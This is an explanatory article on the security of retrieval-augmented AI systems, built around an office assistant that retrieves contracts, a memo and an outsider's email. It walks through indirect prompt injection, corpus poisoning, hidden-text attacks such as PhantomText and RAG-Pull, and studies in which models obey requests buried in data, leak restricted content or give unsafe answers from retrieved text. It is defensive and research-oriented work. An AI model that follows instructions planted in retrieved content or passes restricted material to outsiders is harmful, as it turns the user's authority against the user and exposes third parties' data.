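# Security of Retrieval-Augmented AI Systems: Where Retrieved Content Comes From, Whether It Is Current, and Where It May Go

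## How does a retrieval-augmented system work?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched when the question is asked. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, based on patterns fixed during training. Those patterns don't cover a company's contracts or this morning's email. Retraining could add some of that information, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that it requires access to the model's internal parameters, which many models do not expose, and that it degrades some of the model's existing abilities. A RAG system leaves the model unchanged and adds the fetched documents to its input.

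The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. One of their tests shows how heavily such a system depends on its collection. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. They did not retrain the system between runs, so anyone who can change the collection can change the system's answers, whether or not they maintain the system.

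A small office case will give the stages something to work on. Ana asks an assistant to send a supplier the current payment terms. The assistant can find four documents:

- A, the current contract, which Ana, her colleague Ben and the supplier may read
- B, last year's contract, which has other terms
- C, an internal memo on margins, which only Ana and Ben may read
- D, an email from an outsider, claiming that the terms have changed

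### From documents to an index

A system's builders first choose the sources for its corpus, the collection of documents it retrieves from. Lewis and colleagues used a single frozen snapshot of Wikipedia. An office assistant's corpus may instead include shared folders, web pages and a mailbox. It grows all day, and anyone outside the company who knows an address can add to it by sending an email, which is how D got in.

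Most documents are too long to search or pass to a language model whole, so software cuts them into passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. In *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with passages of 512 tokens, overlapping by 25. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text a language model processes.) They compared eight ways of preparing passages, some of which use a second language model to summarise the document or explain where a passage belongs in it. The more elaborate methods rarely beat plain cutting at a fixed length. Corpus size made a larger difference. With plain cutting and one of the embedding models, the share of relevant documents among the first hundred results fell from about 83% to 57% on one corpus as it grew from 10,000 documents to a million, but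 only from 99% to 95% on the other.

Cutting a document into passages can also destroy an answer before any search takes place. In a contract, for example, the payment terms and the sentence that limits how long they hold may end up in different passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checked for this problem by recording, at each passage length, whether the correct answer had survived the cutting. A passage also loses its document's author, date and permitted readers unless the software copies them across. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the loss of this information on the way into the search system as a problem that still needs research.

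Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so a question about when to pay can match a clause on settling invoices even if they share almost no words. Small models produce 384 numbers per passage, and the largest research models produce about 4,096. The index stores copies of the passages with their embeddings so that software can search them quickly. If Ben edits a contract, deletes it or withdraws somebody's permission to read it, the index keeps the earlier state until some process updates it.

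### From a question to a few passages

When Ana's request arrives, the system computes an embedding for it as well and compares this with the embeddings in the index. The usual score for a question *q* and a passage *p*, each a list of *d* numbers, is their inner product:

*q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d*

If the software first scales every list to length one, this score equals the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The system then returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, called the top *k*. Lewis and colleagues trained with *k* set to 5 and to 10.

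Two properties of this step matter for security. First, a plain top-*k* search returns *k* passages whether or not any of them answers the question. Second, the score measures only similarity in meaning and doesn't account for truth, age or permission. A, B and D may all score well because they all concern payment terms, and an email deliberately worded to resemble the likely question may score highest.

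An older method, still in use alongside embeddings, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Its standard form is BM25. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used embeddings to beat a strong BM25 system by 9 to 19 percentage points on how often the first twenty passages contained the answer. But Lewis and colleagues found BM25 better for checking factual claims, perhaps because such claims are full of names. Many builders therefore use both. In the pipeline of *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026), for instance, one retriever takes the top *k* passages by cosine similarity, another takes the top *k* by keywords, and the software pools the results.

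There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on embeddings alone. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if, for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, some question is to return exactly that set. Suppose that the wanted documents must outscore all others by a margin of at least 2γ. Then the questions for any two different sets must themselves lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit into a space of *d* dimensions. Counting them gives

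*d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of possible sets. For a million documents, *k* = 100 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 425 numbers; for *k* = 1,000 it is 3,296, while embeddings for web-scale search mostly have fewer than 1,000. No real user population asks for every possible set, so the bound does not show that ordinary questions fail. Weller and colleagues answer this with a deliberately easy test, made of sentences about who likes what, on which the best embedding models of 2025 did badly. An assistant can therefore miss a document that is sitting in its index, without any attacker having touched it.

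Many systems add a second step called reranking. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, whereas the first search only compared two lists computed separately. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), this gives a finer ordering. In the experiments of *EncouRAGe* (2025), reranking made the whole process take two to four times as long, and on questions about tables neither of the two rerankers helped noticeably. A reranker of this kind still scores passages only on relevance, so it would not rank D lower for coming from a stranger.

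### From passages to an answer or an action

The application then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer or an action. The context usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the surviving passages. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and passage end to end, and systems still work in much the same way. More text is not always better. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) found that quality declined once the context passed about 2,500 tokens, though she used a small model and the threshold may not hold for larger ones.

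The model then writes its answer, combining the passages with what it learned in training. On one standard test, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, so a correct answer does not prove that the passages supplied it. An answer is supported if its claims follow from the retrieved passages, whether or not those passages are true. An assistant that faithfully repeats D has therefore given a supported answer.

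However, Ana wants something sent, so the model needs tools. A tool is a function, such as searching the mailbox, opening a file or sending an email, that the application runs when the model writes a request for it in an agreed format. Tang and colleagues distinguish designs mainly by who decides the order of the steps. In a pipeline, the developer fixes the order in advance, whereas in an agent, the model chooses while running whether to search, what to search for and how often.

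In the loop tested in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), the model receives the request and the results of earlier tool calls, then chooses either to answer or to retrieve again with a rewritten query. The application carries out the choice, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It also gives the model the current step number and the step limit. Ana's assistant might find A and B in the first round, search for later amendments in the second, find D, and then write to the supplier. What the assistant reads in one round can therefore determine what it searches for and which tool it calls in the next. Each call also sends content to a destination, which is any person, tool, file, service or web address that receives content from the system. An outside search service is a destination even if the agent sends it only a query.

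### Why retrieved text can act as an instruction

The developer's rules, Ana's request and the outsider's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Applications mark the boundaries with tags or headings, but those marks are tokens too, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them. *ASIDE* (2025) attributes this to the first layer of an ordinary model, which represents a word the same way whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. The paper proposes rotating the representation of data so that the two differ from the start. Older software separates instructions from data by design. Database programmers developed techniques to block commands hidden in data after the problem appeared in the 1990s, and modern processors let an operating system mark regions of memory as not executable.

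This can go wrong without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client and told the model to summarise some messages but not to obey any request in them. In one message, a colleague planning a team event asked the reader to confirm receipt, and the model called the function that sends email.

Zverev and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the weakness. They give a model a task and some data, add a short extra request once to the instructions and once to the data, and compare the two outputs. A model that merely joins its inputs together behaves identically in both cases and scores zero. For a practical test, they wrote requests that leave a telltale word in the output if the model carries them out. For example, a model might be asked only to judge the mood of a business report that ends by asking what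 a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model followed the request in the report. On 9,160 such cases, no model they tested separated instructions from data well, and changing the prompt or training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores should not be read as those of current models.

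In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the system retrieves, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems. The attacker needs no access to the model or the victim's account, only a place to put text that the system will later retrieve, such as a web page or an email. The effect depends on which tools the model can use. A model that can only produce text may mislead its user, while one that reads and sends email can give away private data or pass the instructions on to other mailboxes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call such an agent a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that holds one person's authority and uses it for another's ends.

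D, as it stands, makes a claim but contains no instructions. A false claim can still do harm if the system retrieves and repeats it, and deliberately planting false claims for the system to retrieve is one form of corpus poisoning.

### Where confidentiality, integrity and availability can fail

Security engineers traditionally sort failures by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and every stage of a RAG system can damage all three. Confidentiality means that content reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that content and behaviour remain correct and free of unauthorised change. Availability means that legitimate users get the service when they need it.

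| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | A restricted file enters a corpus that many people search | An outsider plants or alters a document | Planted text provokes refusals later |
| Splitting, embedding, indexing | Someone reconstructs text from stolen embeddings | A passage loses its date or its exception | The cut destroys the answer |
| Retrieving, reranking | A passage goes to a user who may not read it | A planted or outdated passage outranks the right one | Irrelevant passages crowd out the needed one |
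| Assembling the context | Restricted text lands beside an outsider's text | An instruction in a passage reaches the model | Long passages use up the space or the budget |
| Generating | The answer paraphrases a restricted passage | The answer repeats a falsehood | The model refuses a legitimate question |
| Calling tools | A message goes to the wrong destination | The agent performs an act nobody asked for | The agent repeats costly calls without end |

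Research has not covered these stages evenly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 studies of attacks and 56 of defences by the first point at which each intervenes. Of the attacks, 42 begin with material planted before retrieval, but only 4 of the defences work mainly at that stage. Experts selected these studies from 552 eligible works, so the figures are a rough guide to the field, but the selection alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

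### Four questions about Ana's message

Suppose the assistant has sent the supplier a short, polite message stating payment terms. When Ana reads it afterwards, she has to ask four questions to know whether it was all right to send.

1. **Where did the material come from, and what has happened to it since?** D claims that the terms have changed. Its sender's name does not establish who wrote it, or whether that person had any say over the contract. A deserves the same question, since somebody may have edited the file after both sides signed it. The record that would settle the matter is the material's provenance.

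2. **Was it still current?** B was a perfectly genuine contract, and last year it was the right one to quote. Freshness has two parts: whether the copy in the index still matches the source, and whether the source itself still holds.

3. **Which passages shaped the message?** All four documents may have been in the context, and the terms in the message could come from any that mentions them, or partly from the model's training. A passage's influence is how much the answer would change if someone removed that passage from the context.

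4. **Was the content allowed to go where it went?** Ana may read C, so the assistant may well have been right to fetch it for her. The supplier may not read it, and the supplier is the one who received the message.

Answering one of these questions satisfactorily does not answer the others. The assistant may have taken authentic, up-to-date terms from A and still have added a sentence disclosing how much room the margins leave.

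## How far does retrieval reduce unsupported answers?

Even without an attacker, Ana's assistant might make something up, which is usually called hallucination. Companies have marketed retrieval as the solution. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected some of their claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its rival Thomson Reuters claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. Some people use "hallucination" to mean a false statement, and others to mean a statement that its source does not support. A system can produce either without the other.

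### Supported answers and true answers

An answer that follows from true passages is true, but an answer may be false if it doesn't follow from the passages or if the passages are false. For example, an assistant that accurately repeats invented terms from D gives a supported but false answer. An answer can also be true without support from the passages, because the model learned the fact in training or produced it by chance. Anyone checking an answer therefore has to check separately whether it follows from the passages, whether the passages are true, and whether the answer is true.

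Retrieval helps because a model can copy from the retrieved text what it would otherwise have to recall. Magesh and colleagues give the example of the year a court decided a case. If the case is obscure, a model working from memory may give a plausible but wrong year. With the court's record in its context, the model only has to copy the year.

The researchers graded truth and support separately, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained something false or cited a source for a claim that the source does not support. When they asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, LexisNexis's tool offered a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was free of hallucination only in the narrowest sense, that its link worked.

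### The same model with and without search

Measuring what retrieval contributes requires running the same model with and without it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports how the company tested that model, makes this comparison on two public question sets. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or particular objects, and FActScore asks for biographies. OpenAI had o3, one of its earlier models, split each answer into claims, look them up on the web and mark each one true, false or unsure. Since o3 was also one of the models under test, it graded its own answers too.

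*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. It used 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, aimed at details that seldom appear in training data. A second model played the user and asked follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims. For all but the programming questions, software looked up each citation, reading the full text where necessary. A claim failed if the source did not exist or did not contain what the model attributed to it.

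| Questions | Model | Failed claims without search | Failed claims with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | o3 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, concepts | gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | o3 | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| LongFact, objects | gpt-5-thinking | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| FActScore, biographies | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| The hard set of Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |

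Search lowered the error rate in every row of the table, but by very different proportions. OpenAI found that without search, o3 got almost a quarter of its claims wrong on biographies, and search removed about three quarters of those errors. On concepts, search removed only about a quarter of the errors. Biographies probably improved more because they consist largely of dates and positions held, which a single page can supply. The figures are for models from 2025, not current ones.

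The rows also measure different things. OpenAI's grader checked whether a claim was true by searching the web, so a falsehood repeated on many websites could mislead the model being tested and then pass the check. Fan and colleagues checked whether the cited source supported the claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation fails and an accurate report of a mistaken paper passes. Their software agreed with two human annotators on whether a source supported a claim in 87.9% of cases, and the humans agreed with each other in 92.5%. Errors of that size could move either rate by several points but probably wouldn't produce a halving. Some of the halving may come from the citations, since a model without search has to generate its references from memory as well as its facts.

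One of their examples shows the kind of error that remains even with search. A model cited a real paper, with the correct details, for the claim that a certain set of test questions covers time-sensitive knowledge. But the paper specifies questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

That set of questions, SimpleQA, asks for short, undisputed facts, and search nearly solves the problem there. In OpenAI's tests without the web, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% correct for the same model with web search, though about 3% of the test's answer key is wrong. Ordinary use falls between SimpleQA and the hard set. On prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and at least one major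 error in 4.8% of its answers. These percentages are approximate, because human reviewers agreed with the grading model on only 75% of claims.

Smaller models may gain nothing from retrieval. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) compares models of various sizes on biomedical questions, with and without retrieval. Averaged over seven sets of open-ended questions, the largest gain for any model was 1.18 points, from 13.06 to 14.24. On closed-ended questions, Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters, fell from 75.7% correct to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on which collection it searched. The choice of model almost always mattered more than the choice of collection. Magesh and colleagues point to one possible cause of such losses, which is that in earlier research, models became less accurate when given passages that looked relevant but weren't.

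### Missing, partial and contradictory passages

When a system with retrieval gives a wrong answer, either the search failed to supply the necessary information or the model failed to use it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to tell these cases apart. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it yields a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence saying that he takes the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

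The definition does not require the answer to be correct, so software can apply it while a system is running, before anyone knows the correct answer. For the same reason, a sufficient context can be false. D alone would be sufficient for a question about the current payment terms. A, B and D contradict one another, and contradictory information counts as insufficient unless the context settles which document governs.

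Joren and colleagues used a language model to sort contexts this way, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then tested four 2024 models on about 1,450 questions from three public datasets. Even with sufficient context, the models gave wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer. Better search alone would not have removed those errors. In some cases, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them.

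With insufficient context, the more capable models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. The researchers believe most of these correct answers came from training. Some questions allowed only yes or no, and in others the passages supplied half of the answer and the model remembered the rest. Blocking every answer with insufficient context would therefore block many correct ones.

Models abstained, or declined to answer, less often with retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with retrieval. The share fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Much of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, since overall accuracy rose. But some abstentions turned into wrong answers, perhaps because having any text on the subject makes a model more confident.

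The way developers score models makes this worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most rankings count only correct answers, which rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A buyer who compared only the accuracy figures would choose o4-mini, which was wrong almost three times as often.

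Joren and colleagues tried to reduce errors with a small statistical model that scores each answer using two signals: whether the context is sufficient, and the language model's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Answers that score below a threshold are withheld. Among the answers still given, the correct share rose by 2% to 10%. On the hardest pairing of model and questions, including the context signal did no better than using the model's estimate alone. Builders can set a strict threshold for uses such as medicine and a looser one for drafting, but a stricter threshold leaves more questions unanswered.

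### Misread sources in law and news

Two studies of finished products show what these errors look like to users. Retrieval could not be switched off in either study, so they measure how often the products fail, not how much retrieval helped.

Magesh and colleagues tested three tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand to avoid suspicion that they had picked ones the tools got wrong, and they graded every answer by hand. Another grader, using only the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

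LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. Its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by in-house lawyers, not case law. It hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but on 62% of the questions it either gave no answer or cited nothing for its main claims.

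All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 answering without retrieval. But when Magesh and colleagues counted only the questions that a tool answered, the two tools from Thomson Reuters and Westlaw were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of retrieval itself, because the products differ from GPT-4 in more than their access to documents.

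Many of the errors came from misreading the retrieved documents. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the court had decided in several cases. In one answer, it presented a defendant company's promise to give users full rights in their digital creations as a ruling of the court. Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Such mistakes are easy to make with legal documents because they describe arguments that the court goes on to reject, and a passage taken from the middle of one may contain only the rejected argument.

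News answers show similar faults on a larger scale. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to study ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions and assessed the answers in 14 languages. They asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible.

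Of the 2,709 answers that the journalists assessed, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31% of answers, a source was missing, was misleading or did not support the claim, while 20% of answers had significant inaccuracies. Gemini raised the sourcing figure, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants.

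In one case, Gemini answered a question about a gesture by Elon Musk using lines from a satirical Radio France programme as evidence. The link it gave led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this material.

The share of answers with significant problems varied widely by type of question. Leaving sourcing aside, it was 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for one about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing. The assistants rarely declined to answer. Across a larger set of 3,113 questions, the EBU counted 17 refusals, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Between the two studies, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, counting only the BBC's own assessments. The assessors work for organisations that may lose readers to these assistants, so their judgements of tone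 or context call for some caution, but there is less reason to doubt them when they find that a linked page does not contain the claim.

### Safe documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, each asked with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. In eight of the models, unsafe answers became markedly more frequent with retrieval or otherwise changed in pattern, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 9.2% of the time with it.

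Harmful paragraphs explain only part of that rise. Two other models judged the retrieved paragraphs and found nothing unsafe in 94.7% of the sets. Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those safe sets, and these answers made up 81.8% of all its unsafe answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe sets.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it drew on an article about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting it. In other answers, the model added harmful knowledge of its own, although its instructions told it to use only the documents. These additions are unsupported answers too, but with worse consequences. An and colleagues suspect that safety training consists mostly of questions without documents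 and does not carry over to summarising documents, but they did not test this.

A later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), narrows the finding. It gave five small open models harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the harmful answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, and random harmless documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the harmful answer. When the documents only covered the same subject, the unsafe rate for three models, including a newer Llama, was roughly the same as without documents or lower. The rate rose slightly for one model and clearly for Qwen-2.5-7B. Random documents produced the lowest unsafe rates, so context length alone cannot explain the increases.

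The two experiments used different questions and different versions of Llama, which may explain why their results for Llama differ. Together they suggest only that some models, but not all, give unsafe answers from safe documents, and that testing a model without retrieval will not reliably show whether it does. A low rate of unsafe answers can also be misleading. An and colleagues found that Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval partly because it was bad at using documents, and it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions.

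### When the support is perfect

In a trial before their main study, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the legal test for restrictions on abortion. It cited a real decision that no court had overturned, but relied on that decision's description of an earlier ruling, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A check that compared the answer with the cited text would have found that the text supported the answer.

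Ana's assistant could go wrong in the same way without making anything up. It may quote last year's terms from B exactly, or repeat the outsider's claim from D. It may also give the supplier a figure from C that is correct, current and accurately reported, but that the supplier should not see.

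## Where did the material come from, and how was it changed on the way?

Ana's assistant has found a contract, A, and an email, D, that disagree about the payment terms. To decide which one to use, Ana needs to know who produced each document and whether anyone has changed it since. Reading them more closely won't settle the question, because a forged document can be as convincing as a genuine one.

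### What a provenance record contains

A useful record names the source (a folder, a mailbox, a web address), the author, the version and the time. It also lists each operation a person or program has performed on the content. Without that list, an accurate record can still mislead. For example, it may show that the legal department wrote a document in January but omit that a program translated it in June.

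An ordinary index records very little about where its material came from or how it was changed. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), which describes a specification and software for managing the documents that AI agents may use, notes that the basic RAG design links each embedding to an identifier and a piece of text, with no field for an author or a version. When a document changes, the usual software overwrites the old passages or only looks for duplicates. If somebody alters a stored passage, nothing in the index reveals it. Builders can add the missing features, but nothing forces them to, because the search works just as well without them.

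A record can also be false, so someone has to check it. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide from an American research institute, lists document hashes, digital signatures and certificates among the methods. It also suggests scoring how far to trust a source by signals such as citation counts, the author's institution and how well the document fits the topic. Those signals are much weaker. For example, D fits the topic perfectly, but an attacker would make sure a planted document did too.

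### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If Ana recorded the hash of A on the day both sides signed it, she can compute the hash again today, and a match shows that the file hasn't changed.

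This works only if she kept the hash somewhere safe, because anyone who can replace the file can also replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature removes that problem. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the file, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. An organisation that both sides trust issues a certificate identifying the public key's owner.

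A valid signature on A therefore shows that somebody with the signer's private key signed exactly this file, and that nobody has changed it since. Ana may be tempted to conclude more than that:

- **That the content is true.** People can sign false statements.
- **That the signer had the authority to make it.** Many mail servers sign every outgoing message automatically, so D may carry a perfectly valid signature from the outsider's own server.
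- **That it still holds.** The signature on B, last year's contract, is as valid today as it was then.

Signatures also fail against insiders, as *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) argues in presenting a defence for US government services that answer citizens' questions. An employee with a valid signing key can change one number in a document and sign the result. Software that checks only the signature will admit the altered document, so against this attacker it is no better than having no check.

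Signing a single file also leaves its earlier versions unprotected. ContextNest links the versions of a document in a hash chain. For version *n*, it computes

*hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ : cₙ : n : editor : time)*

where *cₙ* is the hash of that version's content and *hₙ₋₁* is the previous link. If someone changes an old version, or only its date or its editor's name, the stored hashes from that point on no longer fit. However, the calculation uses no secret. An attacker who can rewrite the whole history can also recompute every link, and the forged chain will look sound. ContextNest makes this harder with checkpoints: each time anyone publishes a document, the software records the current links of all published documents together and chains that record to the previous one. An auditor who keeps one checkpoint hash outside the system can then detect any rewriting of the history before it.

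### PROV and C2PA

Provenance records are more useful if different programs can read them. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for writing such records. Its basic elements are entities (such as files), activities (what happens to them) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). A PROV record for a passage from A could identify the passage as an entity derived from the contract file, splitting as the activity that generated it at a certain time, and the company's indexing software as the agent that carried out the splitting. Readers can follow a chain of such records from a passage back to the original file. PROV does not protect records from alteration, so anyone who relies on one still needs hashes or signatures to know that it is intact.

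C2PA, a standard named after an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record called a manifest to the file itself. The manifest contains statements about how someone made or edited the content and a hash that ties those statements to it. An editing program can add a new manifest that refers to the earlier one. The standard developed around photographs and video, which usually travel as whole files. A RAG system instead extracts the text and discards the rest of the file, including the manifest. Many programs also strip manifests without anyone intending harm, so a missing manifest does not show that a document is forged.

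### From a contract to a remembered fact

Suppose A sets a general payment period of 30 days, with an exception: "The buyer may pay within 60 days if the supplier agrees in writing for that order. This exception ends on 31 December." The table below shows what could happen to the exception in a system that copies only text from one step to the next.

| Step | Text afterwards | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
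| Extraction | Both sentences, as plain text | The list of permitted readers and the link to the signature |
| Splitting | "The buyer may pay within 60 days if the supplier agrees in writing for that order." | The end date, now in the next passage |
| Summarising | "The buyer may pay within 60 days." | The condition |
| Translation | "Zahlungsfrist: 60 Tage" (payment period: 60 days) | The word "may", and the original authors |
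| Storage in memory | "Payment terms: 60 days" | Any connection with A |

Ana's assistant could now tell the supplier that the company pays after 60 days, a claim it would have derived from an authentic, current and correctly signed contract.

The first loss occurs because a file's permissions are usually kept by the system that stores it, so a program that extracts the text gets the words without the list of who may read them. Extraction also makes the file's signature useless for checking the text, because the signature covers the file's exact contents and the extracted text has a different hash, even if every word is intact.

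Splitting text does damage because sentences depend on their neighbours. In Patil's work, software had to determine what each of 2,205 figures in American tax publications referred to, such as a particular deduction or income limit. With 100 patterns for recognising subjects, it succeeded for 87.1% of them. When it could also take the subject from neighbouring sentences in both directions, it succeeded for 98.5%. So for roughly one figure in nine, the software found the subject only in a neighbouring sentence. A split between those two sentences would leave the number without its subject. Even the final version failed on one fragment that read "$2,500 Next."

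A summary is meant to leave things out, so it drops qualifiers. Qualifiers are also lost when a system converts documents into a knowledge graph, a network of short statements such as "buyer – pays within – 60 days". Sulpovar and colleagues call this conversion lossy because it discards nuance, qualification and meaning that depends on context. A builder can reduce the damage by keeping the original passage and using the summary only to find it.

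When a contract is translated from English into German, a record that still names the signatories as authors becomes false, because they agreed to the English text and a translator or a model chose the German wording. Many contracts specify which language version prevails in a dispute, and someone who sees only the translated passage can't tell that it isn't from that version.

Such losses are most dangerous in memory, because some assistants save short notes about what they have learned and retrieve them weeks later. If Ana's assistant saves a figure from C, the internal memo on margins, the note may no longer show that only Ana and Ben may read it, and it could turn up in an answer to someone else. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the contamination of memory across users among the risks of retrieval systems.

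The remedy is to make a new record at every step that gives the input's hash, the operation, and the program or person that performed it, and carries over the date and the permitted readers. ContextNest does part of this for long documents. It keeps a handbook as one document and lets an agent request a single section, which comes with the whole handbook's version, hash and responsible reviewer. An agent that requested only the exception's first sentence would still not see when the exception ends, but it would know which document to open.

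### Text that only the software sees

A text extractor reads the underlying file, which may not contain the same words as the page a person sees. The causes are often innocent. A spreadsheet may have hidden columns, a presentation may have speaker's notes, and a contract may still contain deleted text as tracked changes. When reading a negotiated contract, an extractor might pick up both the agreed payment period and one that the parties struck out, with nothing to distinguish them.

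An attacker can use the same gap by adding text that does not show on the page. A reviewer then approves a document that looks harmless, and the hidden text enters the index. Xu and colleagues' survey of attacks and defences describes PhantomText, a toolkit that hides text in this way to target the document-loading step. Patil cites a success rate of 74.4% for the toolkit.

Invisible characters can also affect the search. Xu and colleagues describe RAG-Pull, an attack that uses them to shift the embedding of a programmer's question towards code the attacker has chosen, without visibly changing the question.

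A signature does not protect against hidden text and may make matters worse. It covers everything in the file, so a manager who reads a page and signs it also signs any words that did not appear on it. A better check uses software to render each page as an image, read the words back from the image, and report any text that only the extractor found. This is slower than plain extraction and will also flag many harmless notes and comments, so somebody has to decide which of them belong in the corpus.

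### Text that the model wrote itself

When the assistant sends its message to the supplier, the mail program stores a copy in Ana's sent folder. If the corpus includes her mailbox, the next search for payment terms may return that copy as an email from Ana, even though the text is a model's paraphrase. Meeting summaries, automatically drafted reports and answers pasted into a company wiki enter a corpus the same way.

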